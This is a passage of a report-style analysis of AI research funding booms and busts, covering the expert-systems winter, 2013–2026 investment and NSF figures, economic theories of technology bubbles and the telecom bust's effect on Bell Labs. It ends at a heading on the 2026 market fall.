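Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, had a similar history. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for making those adjustments in networks with several layers. A conference on neural networks began in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed. Bell Labs trained networks on examples from the US Postal Service to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial check-reading machines. Researchers usually called this work pattern recognition or machine learning. Many of them came from engineering or psychology and had little to do with AAAI.

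Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, make a similar case for a later period. The Semantic Web, prominent from 2001, was an effort to publish web information in a form that programs could reason about, which software agents would then use to carry out tasks for people. This was classic AI based on logic, but the standard classification of computing research places it under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined 16 published diagrams of AI's history and rescaled each to run from minus 10 at its lowest point to plus 10 at its highest. Together, the diagrams show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentions the Semantic Web or software agents.

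This is good evidence that popular histories leave things out. It can't show how severe the winter was, because every diagram's lowest point is scored as minus 10, whether its author drew a small dip or a collapse. Some of the forgotten work was also hyped. A 1996 paper that Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote suggested that companies that did not invest in software agents might be committing commercial suicide. In 1999, its author and one other person conceded that such expectations had been too high.

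The winter also looks different outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to work by the historian Youjung Shin that Haigh cites. South Korea's growth could not have made up for DARPA's withdrawal, but it shows that disappointment with expert systems did not lead every government to cut AI research.

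### Whether this was an autumn in disguise

The winter would have been partly an illusion if enough of the same research was still funded under other names. How severe it looks depends on what one counts as AI. As an invented example, suppose that in 1987 funders spent $100 million on research they called AI and $30 million on speech and pattern recognition. In 1995 they spent $40 million on research they called AI, $25 million on the same kind of work under new names, and $50 million on speech and pattern recognition. Spending under the AI label fell by 60 percent. With the renamed work included, the fall was 35 percent. With speech and pattern recognition also counted in both years, spending fell from $130 million to $115 million, or by less than 12 percent.

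The work that survived tended to be narrow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized subproblems", and Senator observed that funders came to prefer specific applications. Speech recognition and check reading, both supported by large companies, are the kinds of applications that funding would shift toward in an AI autumn.

Still, "winter with narrower aims" is a better description than "autumn". DARPA moved money to numerical computing, which cannot reasonably be called AI. Investors stopped funding AI startups, and grants became harder to get. IBM and Bell Labs had started their statistical work before the bust for their own commercial reasons, so its growth did not come from redirected AI money. The boom had also been mostly narrow from the start, and much of the money that disappeared had been paying for narrow applications. Cyc, the main exception,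 outlived most of the narrow systems around it.

### Senator's comparison with language models

In a 2026 paper, Senator considers what this bust suggests about the boom in LLMs and finds several similarities. LLMs now dominate the field, as expert systems once did. The number of paper titles mentioning LLMs at AAAI's main conference rose from 1 in 2022 to 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the first AAAI conference in 1980, which was much smaller, 8 titles mentioned experts or expert systems. Both techniques capture human knowledge, and both created demand for special hardware.

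Senator also sees a risk of repeating old mistakes. In the 1980s, some AI specialists wrote as if they were scarce enough to choose their sponsors, and he thinks this attitude put off future funders. Developers often started with a technology and then looked for a problem it could solve. He advises researchers to make more careful claims and to start from what users need.

The differences are large:

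| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of knowledge** | Engineers wrote rules by hand | Models learn from text on the internet |
| **Can people inspect it?** | Yes, as explicit rules | Hardly, as it is spread over huge numbers of numerical weights |
| **Hardware** | Small numbers of machines, mostly for research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's richest companies, used alongside other computing equipment |
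| **Investment** | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024 |

US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2024, so investment rose about eightyfold in real terms. Neither figure separates research from other spending. The hardware comparison suggests that today's chipmakers are less fragile than the Lisp machine companies, whose products could be replaced by cheaper general-purpose computers. It is weaker evidence about researchers, who could lose their funding while the chipmakers stayed in business.

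Senator describes three paths for AI research alongside his three endings for a boom. In one, companies reach AGI by building ever larger models, which could threaten humanity. In another, competition leads them to release systems without understanding the risks. A disaster then kills people or causes large financial losses, governments respond with sweeping regulation, and funding dries up for both applications and research. Unlike the expert-systems bust, this winter would come from an accident, and it could happen even if the technology worked well enough to satisfy its customers.

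Senator considers the remaining path far more likely, and hopes for it. It matches his "realism" ending, in which new ideas then take over research. He points to two 2025 reports for candidate ideas. The first is by an AAAI panel that also surveyed 475 people, and it covers 17 topics, including AI reasoning, AI for scientific discovery and AI for social good. The second, from the Computing Research Association, discusses six directions, including systems that combine neural networks with logic, AI in robots and AI on quantum computers.

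This forecast rests mainly on one earlier bust and on Senator's judgment, and he gives no probabilities. He wrote soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, which he says had increased doubts about reaching AGI through larger models. Those doubts predate more than a year of newer systems. His preferred path is only partly a shift to narrow applications, since many of the topics are new approaches to general-purpose AI. He doesn't estimate how much money would be left for either.

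## What the funding figures show since 2013

Historians of the earlier busts have no yearly totals for AI research funding. Analysts have tracked AI funding annually since 2013, but they mostly count investment in companies, only part of which pays for research. By this measure, AI as a whole has had one clear dip, from 2021 to 2023, while several narrow technologies lost most of their funding. Public funding for university research has followed a different pattern.

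### What investors put into AI companies

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains the most widely used series of funding figures. Its main measure, private investment, covers financing such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A wider measure, corporate investment, also includes acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

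| Year | Private investment ($ billion) | All corporate investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Private investment fell 28 percent between 2021 and 2023, then more than tripled in two years. Corporate investment, which includes acquisitions, fell further, by 44 percent, because the value of acquisitions dropped by more than half. Money from an acquisition goes mostly to the company's previous owners, so private investment better indicates how much AI companies had to spend. Senator used corporate investment to compare the expert-systems boom with 2024.

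These figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 12 percent between 2021 and 2023, so the real fall was larger, at about 36 percent. In 2024 private investment was still roughly 10 percent below its 2021 level in real terms, and it passed that level only in 2025. A fall of this size with a recovery within four years is a serious downturn for anyone raising money, but it is mild compared with the collapse of the late 1980s.

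Interest rates rose in 2022 and technology shares fell, so investors pulled back from startups of every kind. AI had made up only about 35 percent of US venture investment in 2021, when financial technology, cryptocurrency and business software were also booming. The recovery therefore doesn't show how investors would react if AI itself disappointed them.

Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) uses data from Quid, a data provider that finds AI companies by searching company descriptions and websites for keywords. Changes in what companies call their work can therefore affect the count. Such renaming made the last AI winter look deeper, and it can make growth look faster during a boom. The number of newly funded AI companies rose 71 percent in 2025, to 3,499, but part of that rise may come from ordinary software companies that have started to describe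 themselves as AI companies.

### The first nine months of 2026

Crunchbase, another data company, publishes quarterly figures that are more recent than Stanford's. Adding them to the end of the Stanford series would show a large fall that never happened, because Crunchbase counted $211 billion of private AI funding for 2025, against Stanford's $344.7 billion. *How much money is going into AI*, from the spending tracker AIAIAI.FYI, gives 2026 figures based on Crunchbase's data of $242 billion for the first quarter, about $143.5 billion for the second and $102 billion for the third. The second-quarter figure is the site's estimate, because Crunchbase said only that AI took more than 70 percent of that quarter's $205 billion. The three quarters total about $488 billion, more than twice Crunchbase's count for all of 2025.

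Most of the 58 percent fall in quarterly funding, from $242 billion to $102 billion, comes from one deal, so it is weaker evidence of a bust than it looks. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists a $122 billion round by OpenAI in the first quarter. If Crunchbase counted that round in full, the rest of the AI market raised about $120 billion in the first quarter and $102 billion in the third, a fall of 15 percent.

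In the third quarter, a record 27 companies, not all of them in AI, raised rounds of $1 billion or more, up from 14 in the first quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). AI's share of venture funding was 64 percent, lower than in the two previous quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

Smaller companies may be having a harder time. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that AI took 82.7 percent of the value of US venture deals through September, while the number of deals worldwide fell. A startup with a narrow product and no famous founder could therefore struggle to raise money even in a record year. These figures predate the sharp fall in AI shares that autumn.

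### Falls and rebounds in single technologies

Total AI funding can hold steady while funding for individual technologies rises and collapses. In December 2026, the business news site Huxiu published *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles"), a study by the Chinese publication Beating that breaks funding down by technology. Its researchers built a database of 914 companies and 1,742 financing and valuation events. They sorted the companies into 15 "narratives", each a technology that had once excited investors, from expert systems and Lisp machines to self-driving cars and large models. They then added up each narrative's financings by year and converted them to 2025 dollars. Based on US consumer prices, a dollar raised in 2021 counts as nearly $1.20.

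The researchers could compare 84 of these yearly totals with the year before. In 14 cases, or one in six, funding had fallen by more than half. Three narrow technologies had especially deep falls from their peak year to the two years after it:

- **Computer vision** lost 67 percent after 2020.
- **AI in healthcare** lost 75 percent after 2021.
- **Enterprise AI and automation** lost 86 percent. Companies in this group raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then less than $700 million a year.

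Investment in AI as a whole held up much better. Beating notes that Stanford's private investment series has never halved in a single year, and that its largest fall was 22 percent, in 2022. Beating concludes that investors leave particular technologies but rarely leave AI altogether. On this view, the late 1980s were the only real winter, because that was the only time money and people left together.

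Investors returned to some of the fields they had abandoned. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. Funding for drug discovery rose from $100 million in 2022 to $8.9 billion in 2026, and funding for AI chips rose from $900 million in 2023 to $15.4 billion. Investors came back to self-driving even though its promoters had kept only six of the 95 dated public promises about it in the database.

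The second wave of money went to fewer companies. In self-driving, the largest recipient between 2016 and 2021, Cruise, received 23 percent of the funding, while Waymo received 68 percent between 2024 and 2026. In drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs received 55 percent of the second wave. Waymo and Isomorphic Labs both belong to Alphabet, Google's parent, so these two rebounds depend heavily on one owner's projects and are weaker evidence that investors in general regained interest in narrow AI.

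Meanwhile the frontier labs grew from a minor category into the largest one:

| Year | Raised by frontier labs (billions of 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 18.0 |
| 2024 | 29.9 |
| 2025 | 93.1 |
| 2026, first 11 months | 294.2 |

After 2021, funding moved away from narrow applications, the opposite of an AI autumn. Investors put less money into image recognition, office automation and healthcare, and much more into companies building general-purpose systems. Stanford's breakdown for 2025 fits this pattern, although its categories are rough. The category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion, while medicine and healthcare received $11.8 billion and pharmaceuticals $10.6 billion. Narrow AI was not safe from funding cuts in this period or in the 1980s.

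The frontier labs' growth also weakens the reassuring half of Beating's argument. Investors kept total funding up by moving money between fields, which worked because no single field held most of it. If investors now lost faith in frontier labs, self-driving and drug discovery together would have to grow more than tenfold to replace what the labs raised in 2026.

### How the choice of companies could mislead

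Beating looked for companies that had mattered in each technology, using industry rankings, stock exchange listings, lists of dead companies and research reports, rather than drawing a random sample. Including dead companies was a good decision, since a database of survivors would hide the busts. But 1,742 events over several decades is a small set compared with the 5,505 private AI investments Stanford counts in 2025 alone.

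Selecting companies for importance probably exaggerates the falls in funding. Rankings published during a boom are full of companies that were raising money then. A company that entered computer vision in 2022, when few people were writing about the field, was less likely to appear in any ranking, so its funding could be missing from the figures for years of low investment. The drug discovery figure for 2022 is so low that one or two omitted deals could change it a lot.

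Hindsight could exaggerate the rise in funding for frontier labs. A researcher in 2026 knows which labs became important and will trace their early funding rounds. Labs that raised money in 2022 and then disappeared are easier to miss, and each omission makes the starting figure too small. Such omissions can't account for growth of more than two hundredfold, but they make the exact multiple unreliable.

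Companies also change how they describe themselves. A business that sold "process automation" in 2021 may sell "AI agents" today, with many of the same staff and customers. If the database lists the company's new funding under the new technology, some of the 86 percent fall is due only to relabeling.

Even a perfect database of funding by technology would not show whether investors had moved money from one technology to another. Funding for a single technology usually swings more than the total, and it usually falls after its best year. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten technologies, and the next year funding for one falls 80 percent while funding for each of the others rises 10 percent. The total rises from $100 billion to $101 billion, though perhaps no investor moved any money out of the losing technology and into another. To show that investors moved their money, a study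 would have to follow the same investors from deal to deal.

Beating's comparison with AI as a whole also needs care, because its total comes from Stanford, which doesn't adjust for inflation. Measured the same way as enterprise AI, by comparing the peak with the average of the next two years in constant dollars, private AI investment fell by about 32 percent. That is still far less than 67 to 86 percent, so the main finding holds. The claim that capital has never left AI since the late 1980s has weaker support, because Stanford's series begins in 2013 and misses the years after the dot-com crash of 2000.

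### What the US government has paid for

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a large share of American university research in computing. For two years running, the White House has asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first request and, as of early December 2026, had not decided on the second.

| Fiscal year | White House request | House | Senate | Final |
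|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $7 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7 billion | $8.8 billion | Undecided |

The 2027 request figure comes from the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) and excludes $900 million in separate funding for an Antarctic research ship, which would bring the total to $4.86 billion. The Senate's figures are in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* for 2026 and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. For the House, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, reports $7 billion, similar to the year before.

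Under the House figure, NSF funding would fall by $1.75 billion, or 20 percent. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* lowers spending by only $670 million across all the agencies it covers, so House members chose to cut the NSF by much more than their overall savings required. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

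Even the White House's proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation (NSF) largely spare AI. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the 2026 request would keep AI and quantum research at their current levels while cutting the rest of the agency deeply. The 2027 request sets aside $655 million for AI. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) puts the NSF's current AI spending at about $700 million a year. If the two figures cover the same programs, AI funding would fall by about 6 percent while the agency's regular budget fell by 55 percent, and AI's share of that budget would rise from 8 to about 16 percent.

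Congress can protect a budget more easily than it can make officials award grants at the usual pace, so the final budget shows only part of what researchers experience. The NSF's budget hardly changed in fiscal year 2025, but the agency awarded 8,377 grants, a 21 percent decrease according to AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the NSF, argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the appropriations committees never stopped defending the agency, but its standing with the White House collapsed.

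### Whether universities could have a winter of their own

In principle, academic AI research could suffer a deep and lasting cut during a private boom, because investors and legislators answer to different people and startup investment doesn't replace university grants. A boom may make such a cut easier to defend, since officials can argue that industry already pays for AI. This would not be an AI winter as defined here, because total funding would keep growing, but it would still hurt doctoral students whose advisers lost grants.

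The NSF figures don't show such a winter so far. For one to happen, Congress would have to accept cuts that it rejected for 2026, and the NSF would then have to stop protecting AI funding. Related fields that AI research relies on could lose funding sooner. Machine learning groups also draw on mathematicians, statisticians and cognitive scientists, and the 2027 request would close the NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, moving only some of its grants elsewhere. Military, health and energy agencies also fund academic AI research, so a cut at the NSF could be larger or smaller than the change in funding for the whole field.

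The gap between universities and companies is much better documented. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in figures reproduced by Stanford HAI, that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. That is roughly 17 times the NSF's annual spending on AI, and it excludes the two companies' salaries. An academic group can keep its grant and still lose the ability to repeat the most important experiments in its field.

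How much this harms research depends on what universities are expected to do. They already can't compete with companies at training the largest models, and a slightly larger NSF budget wouldn't change that. But they can still study models that companies release, develop theory, and work on questions with no obvious customer. This work costs little compared with a frontier lab's computing, so a modest cut in public funding could end much of it without noticeably changing total investment. Schank's worry in 1984 that well-paid applied work would draw people away from science applies here too, and universities may face a shortage of researchers before a shortage of grants.

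### Money that the series miss

Large technology companies pay for much of their AI research out of their own revenue. When Google funds a team at DeepMind, no investor buys a stake, so nothing appears in Stanford's or Crunchbase's totals. A company could double its AI research or close half its laboratories without changing either total. Company accounts only partly fill this gap, because they usually report research and development as one sum without separating out AI.

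Frontier labs could also drop out of the private investment figures by going public. According to Beating, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Stanford counts public offerings in corporate investment but not in private investment, so if other labs follow, its private investment figure could fall steeply while the labs have as much money as before.

The money missing from the figures for China comes largely from the state. Stanford HAI counts $12.4 billion of private AI investment there in 2025, one twenty-third of the American total. It warns that this leaves out government guidance funds, which are run by the state to earn a return and serve official priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The Chinese data firm IT Juzi counted about 150 billion yuan of AI financing in 2025, or roughly $21 billion,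 and more than twice that in the first half of 2026. A series that leaves out state funds could miss either a Chinese boom or a withdrawal by the Chinese government.

Databases can also miss the companies themselves. In 2021 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used machine learning to find Chinese companies active in AI, then looked them up in Crunchbase and another commercial database. Most had no AI label there.

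Even a complete count of investment would not show how much of it pays for research. A lab may spend the money it raises on scientists, computing for experiments, computing to answer customers' questions, or sales. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, split almost evenly between research and development and running its models for users, and that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion, of which about $4.1 billion went to research and development. Those shares can change quickly. If customers' use doubled and the computing budget stayed the same, a lab might have to take chips away from its researchers, which would shrink its research even in a year of record investment.

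## Theories of why research funding booms and busts

Funding figures show when money arrived and left, but not why. Economists and modelers have explained technology booms by over-investment, changes in the risk that shareholders bear, and a historical cycle in which a crash comes before broad use. These explanations concern sales, share prices or investment in general, so using them to predict research funding requires an extra step.

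### Over-investment in linked technologies

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, simulate a network of technologies in which growth in one enlarges the market for its neighbors, as the transistor did for the rest of computing. Their basic network has ten technologies, each with about five neighbors. Four quantities change over time for each technology:

| Symbol | Quantity | Rate of change |
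|---|---|---|
| x | Supply of the product | bz − dx |
| y | Unmet demand for it | ry(1 − y/u) − αxy |
| z | Investment in it | αxy − cz |
| u | Market capacity, the most demand the market can hold | σ × Σ(yₖ − y), or zero if that is negative |

Here yₖ is the demand for a neighboring technology, and the other letters are fixed rates. Investment creates supply at rate b, supply fades at rate d, investment fades at rate c, and demand recovers at rate r. The most important rates are α, which sets how strongly sales attract new investment, and σ, which sets how fast growth spreads between technologies.

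A cycle begins with high demand and little supply. Sales, represented by αxy, bring in investment, which gradually builds up supply. Demand starts to fall once supply satisfies it faster than it recovers. With the model's standard values (r = 0.01 and α = 0.005), this happens by the time supply passes 2 units. Over-investment occurs because investment can keep rising for a while after demand starts to fall, since sales depend on supply as well as demand and supply is still growing. Eventually sales become too weak to replace the investment that fades away, and investment collapses. With no sales at all, it would halve in about 14 time units. Supply then shrinks, and demand slowly recovers, taking at least 70 time units to double.

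In a single market with a fixed capacity of 100, investment is too weak to sustain any supply if α is below 0.001. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and it cycles indefinitely at higher values. The upper threshold is inversely proportional to market capacity, so larger markets are easier to destabilize. With α at 0.001, a single market would begin to cycle once its capacity passed about 500.

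In the network, market capacity can grow but never shrink, so a stable market can become unstable. When α and σ are both 0.001, the technologies overshoot and then settle. If σ is 0.005 instead, they go through irregular booms and busts that generally get larger until demand falls to zero. Roman and Bertolotti call this regime chaotic because small initial differences grow. They estimate the growth at about 0.1 percent per time unit, so a difference would double in roughly 700 time units. Networks with a few highly connected technologies become chaotic at lower values of α or σ.

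Nobody knows which values would describe AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose theirs to illustrate typical behavior and did not fit them to data. They compared the simulated booms by eye with 6.1 million transactions in non-fungible tokens, a type of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. The simulated and real patterns look alike, but many other mechanisms could produce a similar pattern. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that an AI winter is plausible but not inevitable, and they give no date.

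Roman and Bertolotti's model can't easily represent an autumn. Each technology attracts investment only through its own sales, so investors have no common pool of money to move between technologies. All the technologies have the same rates, so none is more general than another. Market capacity never shrinks, so investors never discover, as buyers of expert systems did, that a technology was less useful than they had hoped. The model also doesn't separate research from other investment, although they recommend that governments spend more on basic research during downturns.

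### Falling share prices without irrational investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) offers an explanation based on risk for crashes in technology shares, which people often blame on irrational investors. A new technology starts on a small scale, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. If it fails at this stage, investors who own many different shares lose little. As the evidence improves, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. A disappointment would then make almost everyone poorer, including investors who own many different shares. Investors demand a higher return for taking this risk, so they pay less for the same expected profits.

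Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year and want a 10 percent return. They will pay $100. Good news raises the expected value to $121, and the price rises to $110. More good news raises the expected value to $130, but by now the whole economy seems likely to adopt the technology, and investors want a 30 percent return. The price falls back to $100 despite the good news.

Comparing a technology that the wider economy will never adopt with one that it adopts immediately gives the size of this effect. For the same expected profits, the logarithms of their share prices differ by γA²s², where γ is investors' aversion to risk, s² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain in productivity, and A increases with the time left for that gain to matter. A very uncertain technology that spreads quickly should therefore have the sharpest crash.

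Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy adopted the technology in about 2 percent of them. In those cases, the ratio of the new companies' share prices to the book value of their assets rose and then fell, on average over five years. Historians study these rare successes, but investors at the time can't know they are living through one. Pástor and Veronesi's real examples are the internet and American railroads before the Civil War. Between 1997 and 2002, Nasdaq shares became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, as their account predicts.

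In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model and found that share prices fall only if the economy has to accept or reject the technology on one fixed date. Close to that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, which makes risk jump. If firms can adopt whenever they like, risk rises gradually and share prices keep climbing. The price-to-book ratio still falls, but only because book value grows faster than price. They got the same result with 16 combinations of parameters, although extreme values could bring the crash back.

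Gutierrez and Ready also dispute the internet example. Pástor and Veronesi's mechanism requires profitability to keep improving while share prices fall, but internet companies' profitability fell sharply during the crash. AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together through December 2025, when Gutierrez and Ready's data end.

Pástor and Veronesi take inventions as given, so their model has no research budgets. For AI, the model mainly implies that a fall in share prices wouldn't prove the technology had failed. Given Gutierrez and Ready's criticism, a crash caused by the technology's success looks possible but unlikely. Such a crash could still hurt a frontier lab that sells shares to pay its researchers.

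### Perez's crash before a golden age

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies the history of technology, offers the account closest to an AI autumn. She divides the past 250 years into five technological revolutions, which began with factories in the 1770s, railways in the 1830s, steel and electricity in the 1870s, cars and mass production in the 1910s, and microprocessors in the 1970s. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) defines a revolution as a cluster of related technologies that can transform the whole economy. Each revolution usually includes new infrastructure and a cheap input that every industry needs, such as a source of energy.

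In Perez's theory, a technological revolution starts with an installation period, in which financiers pay for experiments and infrastructure. The revolution is at first "a small fact and a big promise", according to a passage of her 2002 book quoted by Stratechery, a technology business newsletter. Speculation then creates a bubble, which bursts. In the deployment period that follows, companies reinvest their profits and the technology becomes normal practice throughout the economy. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) treats the collapse of the bubble and the recession after it as the turning point between the two periods.

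Perez compares AI to plastics, which spread through every industry in the middle of the mass-production revolution, and does not regard it as a new revolution. In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), she says she has never seen a golden age arrive without a crash. She thinks it also requires governments to direct finance toward productive uses, as they did after the 1930s.

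On Perez's account, an AI crash would drive out speculators, and businesses would then put the technology to practical use. This resembles an autumn, but businesses could rely on general-purpose AI as much as on narrow applications. Her theory concerns investment and economic growth rather than research funding, and companies could spend decades deploying existing AI while closing their research laboratories.

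A more serious problem is that the dates keep moving:

- **2002.** The economist W. Brian Arthur, in a remark collected under *In the Press* on Carlota Perez's website, used the theory to argue that the golden age was still to come.
- **2011.** Perez told a conference that the world was between the two periods, according to *Interviews and Podcasts* on Carlota Perez's website.
- **2017.** strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?* suggested that the malaise since 2007 might be about to end.
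- **2020.** Perez discussed the turning point as current in another podcast.
- **2022.** She published six reasons why the installation period had lasted so long, listed under *Articles and Blogs* on Carlota Perez's website. The main ones were China and a global financial system detached from the rest of the economy.
- **2024 and 2025.** She wrote that the world was on the threshold of a golden age, then warned of a crash before AI could reach one.

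The crashes of 2000 and 2008 both looked like the turning point, but neither led to the golden age Perez expected. If supporters can always wait for the next crash, the theory is hard to disprove. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) raises the possibility that deployment has already happened under Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook, which grew by reinvesting their own profits. Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) asks whether AI has begun a new cycle. If it has, deployment could be decades away.

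### What happened to the telecom networks

The telecom bust after 2000 is a good test of these accounts because the industry had both expensive new networks and famous laboratories. In the 1990s, new carriers spent heavily on optical fiber, thin glass strands that carry data as light, but demand fell far short of the capacity they had built. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), telecom companies had run up several trillion dollars of debt, which they had to repay from shrinking revenue. Many failed, and the survivors drastically cut capital spending.

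Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* describes the glut in June 2001. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, a fiber manufacturer disputes such figures and argues that analysts misunderstood how carriers used their networks. Falling prices are clearer evidence of a glut. Light Reading reports that the cost of leasing capacity on long routes fell by an average of 70 percent in two years. The annual price of a line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000.

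Carriers eventually activated some of the fiber that had been unused for years, partly to carry phone calls over the internet, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006). But a 2023 message on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, suggests that carriers never used much of the fiber from around 2000, because better fiber came on the market and some of them pulled it through empty pipes they had buried during the boom. The writer said he or she had no firm data. Communications of the ACM also reports that miles of boom-era cable still carry no data, even as companies lay more.

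This partly supports Perez. During the bubble, investors paid for infrastructure that later companies could use cheaply, although the buried pipes may have been more useful than the fiber.

### What happened to Bell Labs

Research did worse than the networks. Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor, by then belonged to Lucent Technologies, which sold equipment to the carriers. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) reports that Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999. About 60 of them did basic research in the physical sciences, down from around 110 a few years earlier. At AT&T, which had kept a separate laboratory, research funding fell from almost $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004.

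The fall in headcount at Bell Labs may exaggerate the initial loss of research. Lucent was spinning off its components business as Agere, which employed 275 former Bell Labs scientists. If the 1999 count included them, their move explains nearly half of the fall. But Agere then laid off many of them, so the move didn't protect their research for long.

Lucent's budget shows how a drop in equipment purchases can lead to a cut in research. When the carriers stopped buying equipment, Lucent lost much of its revenue. Its head of research promised to keep spending 12 to 13 percent of revenue on research and development, and about 1 percent went to Bell Labs. Because revenue was shrinking, keeping the percentage constant still meant less money for research. The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory* reports that Lucent lost $11.9 billion and eliminated 30,000 jobs in fiscal year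 2002.

The bust was not the only cause. Until the US government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984, local phone companies paid for Bell Labs through a levy on their revenue. The breakup ended that arrangement and exposed the laboratories to competition. Even so, the number of researchers at Bell Labs and the monopoly's successor companies rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 in 2001. The breakup may have changed the kind of research more than the amount. Researchers told the National Research Council that their laboratories were already moving toward short-term projects in the late 1990s, while still hiring.

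By 2006, insiders and outside observers estimated that 80 to 90 percent of research at these laboratories was short-term. Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008) reports that only four scientists remained in Bell Labs' fundamental physics department. The head of research disagreed that basic research was over, and said that about 20 percent of his 850 staff still did undirected research (Feder, *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, 2008).

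Corporate telecom research therefore both shrank and narrowed, which resembles a winter more than an autumn. The whole field may have suffered less, because some prominent researchers moved to universities and academic papers partly replaced those from industry. Nobody has a reliable total for telecom research funding, because the US government did not track it separately.

Buried pipes can sit empty for years and still be useful, but a research team needs salaries and is hard to rebuild once its members leave. An AI crash could therefore leave plenty of cheap computing power and still destroy laboratories. Among today's companies, chipmakers are most like Lucent, because their revenue comes from other companies' capital spending. Google is safer because its older businesses can pay for AI research, much as telephone customers once paid for Bell Labs. But no regulator guarantees that money,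 and Google's managers could spend it on something else.

### Few cases and no standard curve

All these accounts rest on very few cases. Perez describes five technological revolutions, the latest still unfinished, and Pástor and Veronesi examine two. The accounts also cover only technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often a crash leads to broad use. In an essay quoted on Perez's website, Lü Peng warns that if a technology stays too weak for too long, broad use won't follow the end of its bubble.

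The hype cycle, a curve that Gartner introduced in 1995, has similar problems. In this model, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover to a lasting plateau as people learn what it is good for. The curve has no standard measure of expectations and no fixed timescale, so if a technology hasn't recovered, a supporter can always say it is still in the trough.

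Funding doesn't reliably follow this curve. In Beating's figures, investors returned to self-driving cars but not to office automation. Venture funding for telecom fell from nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000 to about $560 million a quarter two years later. It stayed near that level into 2006, even though wireless service was widely used by then, with almost 208 million accounts in the United States at the end of 2005.

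In Roman and Bertolotti's simulations, too, the same equations can produce either one overshoot followed by stability or repeated booms that end in collapse. Only the first pattern looks like a hype cycle, but an observer who had seen just the initial fall might not be able to tell the two apart. To find out how common recoveries are, researchers would have to choose a set of technologies before their outcomes were known and then track the failures as carefully as the successes.

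## The market fall of 2026 and how it could reach research budgets

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, while the largest technology companies were spending more than ever on data centers. The drop hurts researchers only if their funders find cash harder to get, which is less likely for funders with large profits from other businesses.

### What the largest companies spend

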